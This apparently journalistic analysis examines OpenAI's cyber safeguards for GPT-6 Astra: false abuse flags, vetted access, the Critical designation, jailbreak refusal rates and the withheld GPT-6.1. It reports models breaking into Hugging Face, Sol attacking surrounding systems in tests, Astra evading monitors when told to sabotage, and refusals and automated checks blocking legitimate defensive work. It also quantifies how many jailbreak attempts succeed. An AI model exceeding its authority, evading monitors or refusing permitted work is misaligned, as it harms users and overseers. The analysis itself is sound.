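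Correcting a mistaken flag remains hard. According to the help page, negative feedback on a response doesn't immediately remove account-level checks, and users should contact OpenAI's support staff if the system keeps blocking harmless work. In August a paying customer, horiyuko157, reported in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* that they had received a warning after ordinary work on web pages and that an automated reviewer had turned down their appeal. If the report is accurate, OpenAI used one AI system with unknown error rates to check another.

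### Trusted access

OpenAI's main remedy for security professionals is Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that checks who is making a request. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the code or from an intruder who has stolen it. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply for a whole team. According to Vaughan, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber in April for a smaller set of vetted organisations and researchers. This version refuses fewer requests and can reverse-engineer compiled programs.

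Without such a program, honest users can only try to show their good intentions through what they write. Vaughan advises developers to state their defensive purpose first and to leave a note for Codex saying that a project "has no offensive security purpose". This may well reduce false positives, but an attacker can copy the same sentence, and false reassurances misled most of the judge models in Ray's experiments. The advice helps only if OpenAI's classifier responds to such reassurances, which would also make the classifier weaker.

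Identity checks give OpenAI evidence that is harder to fake. But the company acknowledges that malicious users may still get in, that its verification supplier may make mistakes, and that banned users may return under new names. It also continues to monitor members, who can lose access if they often ask for harmful actions. Vetting doesn't address attackers who divide a campaign into steps that each look low-risk. OpenAI lists this among the remaining dangers and calls it under-studied.

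The program helped less during an emergency. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack but was refused, and had to turn to an open-source Chinese model. A company under attack can't wait for an application to go through, so defenders need to get access in advance. The episode also supports the argument that strict filters send defenders to models outside the developer's control, a risk that was only hypothetical in the debate over Fable 5.

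### The evidence that Astra is Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. Since the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and monitoring that could interrupt a risky action.

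OpenAI had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Ending the pause thus depended on a condition, as it does for a reactor channel, but OpenAI wrote the condition during the pause and judged for itself when it had met it.

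OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the Critical designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on this set as well. During this testing, Astra found and used two *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about.

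OpenAI's experts then directed Astra at well-defended software. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and one browser and one operating system aren't the "many" critical systems in its definition, so the designation still involved some judgement. But a few working exploits are enough to prove that a model can write them, which is much easier than showing that it won't, since even thousands of refusals don't prove that.

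### What the other 8.5% allows

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini points out that Astra therefore complied with the other 8.5%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts, some about cybersecurity, that attacking models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. The 91.5% probably comes from this set. If so, Astra should refuse plain harmful requests more often than that, and its gain over Sol may look larger than it is, because the prompts were partly selected for beating older models. But nobody had adapted the prompts to Astra, as a real attacker would. OpenAI made the test more informative by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used in training.

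Suppose each try has an independent 8.5% chance of working. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1 - 0.915^n$$

An attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals after eight tries and a 95% chance after 34. Against Sol, six tries would have been enough for a 95% chance. The better refusals are an improvement, since an attacker needs about six times as many tries, but refusals alone are still far too weak for a model at the Critical level. They are also too weak if success depends on a prompt's wording rather than on luck, because anyone who has one of the few prompts that work can reuse it.

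In normal use, OpenAI relies on classifiers as well as Astra's own refusals, but the jailbreak tests in the system card leave the classifiers out. To use a made-up figure, if the classifiers stopped 90% of what the model let through, and their errors were independent of the model's, only 0.85% of tries would succeed. An attacker would then need about 80 tries for an even chance of success, and by that point would probably have been flagged often enough to lose the account. However, the model and the classifiers may fail on the same requests, as stacked filters often do.

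OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company assesses as higher risk. This concentrates the safety margin on suspicious accounts, which is better than blocking everyone if the assessment is accurate. But if a series of false flags caused the assessment, the developer gets a more restrictive model as well as extra checks.

### The functions OpenAI held back

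OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak program, which gives vetted users access for defensive work, would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version supports defensive tasks such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocks it from creating exploits.

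OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a group of "alpha testers" that it declined to name. A spokesperson told Forlini that the group included the US government and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The company planned to extend access through a tier called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

OpenAI left these functions in the model and restricted access to them. Ordinary users and alpha testers use the same underlying model, and refusals, classifiers and account checks determine what each group gets. Reviewing code for weaknesses is also as hard to distinguish from looking for a way to attack it as it was for Fable 5. The restriction therefore protects the public only as well as the filters work. Vetting users let OpenAI make the public filters strict, since the defenders with the strongest claim to access could bypass them.

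Defenders outside the program have to wait, and OpenAI told reporters that the limits would stop some legitimate work. Its researcher Fouad Matin defended the limits in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026), arguing that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective. Both points are true, and how to weigh them depends on how many capable defenders remain outside the program, which OpenAI hasn't said. A small company that runs a hospital's software may need Astra's help as much as a government agency does, but it is less likely to be in the program.

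The safeguards can also interrupt people who aren't doing security work. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and has warned that this could stop harmless tasks, particularly long ones. In ChatGPT and Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action before continuing. When a developer's own software calls Astra, there may be no person to ask, and the task stops.

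The change log of the OpenAI system card runs to 29 September and contains no entry about loosening the cyber restrictions. In September OpenAI also added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and *dots*, which are agents built on Astra that run continuously. Such agents send far more requests than a person does, which makes any count of flags per account harder to interpret.

OpenAI's developer documentation now separates Daybreak Blue from Daybreak Red, which covers specialised cyber models and requires its own approval. Even Blue applies only to the particular person or service, project, model and product that OpenAI approved. This limits the damage from a stolen account but requires more applications. OpenAI may temporarily limit a user's access while it reviews flagged activity, and it says it is still calibrating the checks, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Neither document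 reports the share of harmless security requests that the checks stop in actual use, which is the figure needed to judge the calibration.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld entirely

Citing safety concerns, OpenAI decided at the end of September not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

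OpenAI could release the first Astra with restrictions because the main danger came from what certain users might ask for. It could filter requests on a subject and vet the people who needed access to it. With another model, the danger could come from the model's own conduct. A model that exceeds its authority can do so during any task that gives it tools, even a harmless one set by a trusted user, so neither trusted access nor subject filters would prevent it.

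The obvious alternative is a monitor that stops unauthorised actions, and OpenAI already runs one on Astra. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. Although these tests don't show that Astra would do this without being told to, they make the monitor a doubtful main safeguard for any model that might itself misbehave.

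Withholding GPT-6.1 also did relatively little harm to users, who kept the first Astra and missed only the improvement. Fable 5's users similarly fell back on Opus 4.8 in June, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 before anyone had come to depend on it.

The decision came less than a month after OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next, which needs its own tests.

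Withholding GPT-6.1 from the public doesn't make it safe inside OpenAI. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased, and OpenAI was testing it with production safeguards switched off. If OpenAI continues to use or train GPT-6.1, the people at risk still depend on the isolation and monitoring the company introduced in August.
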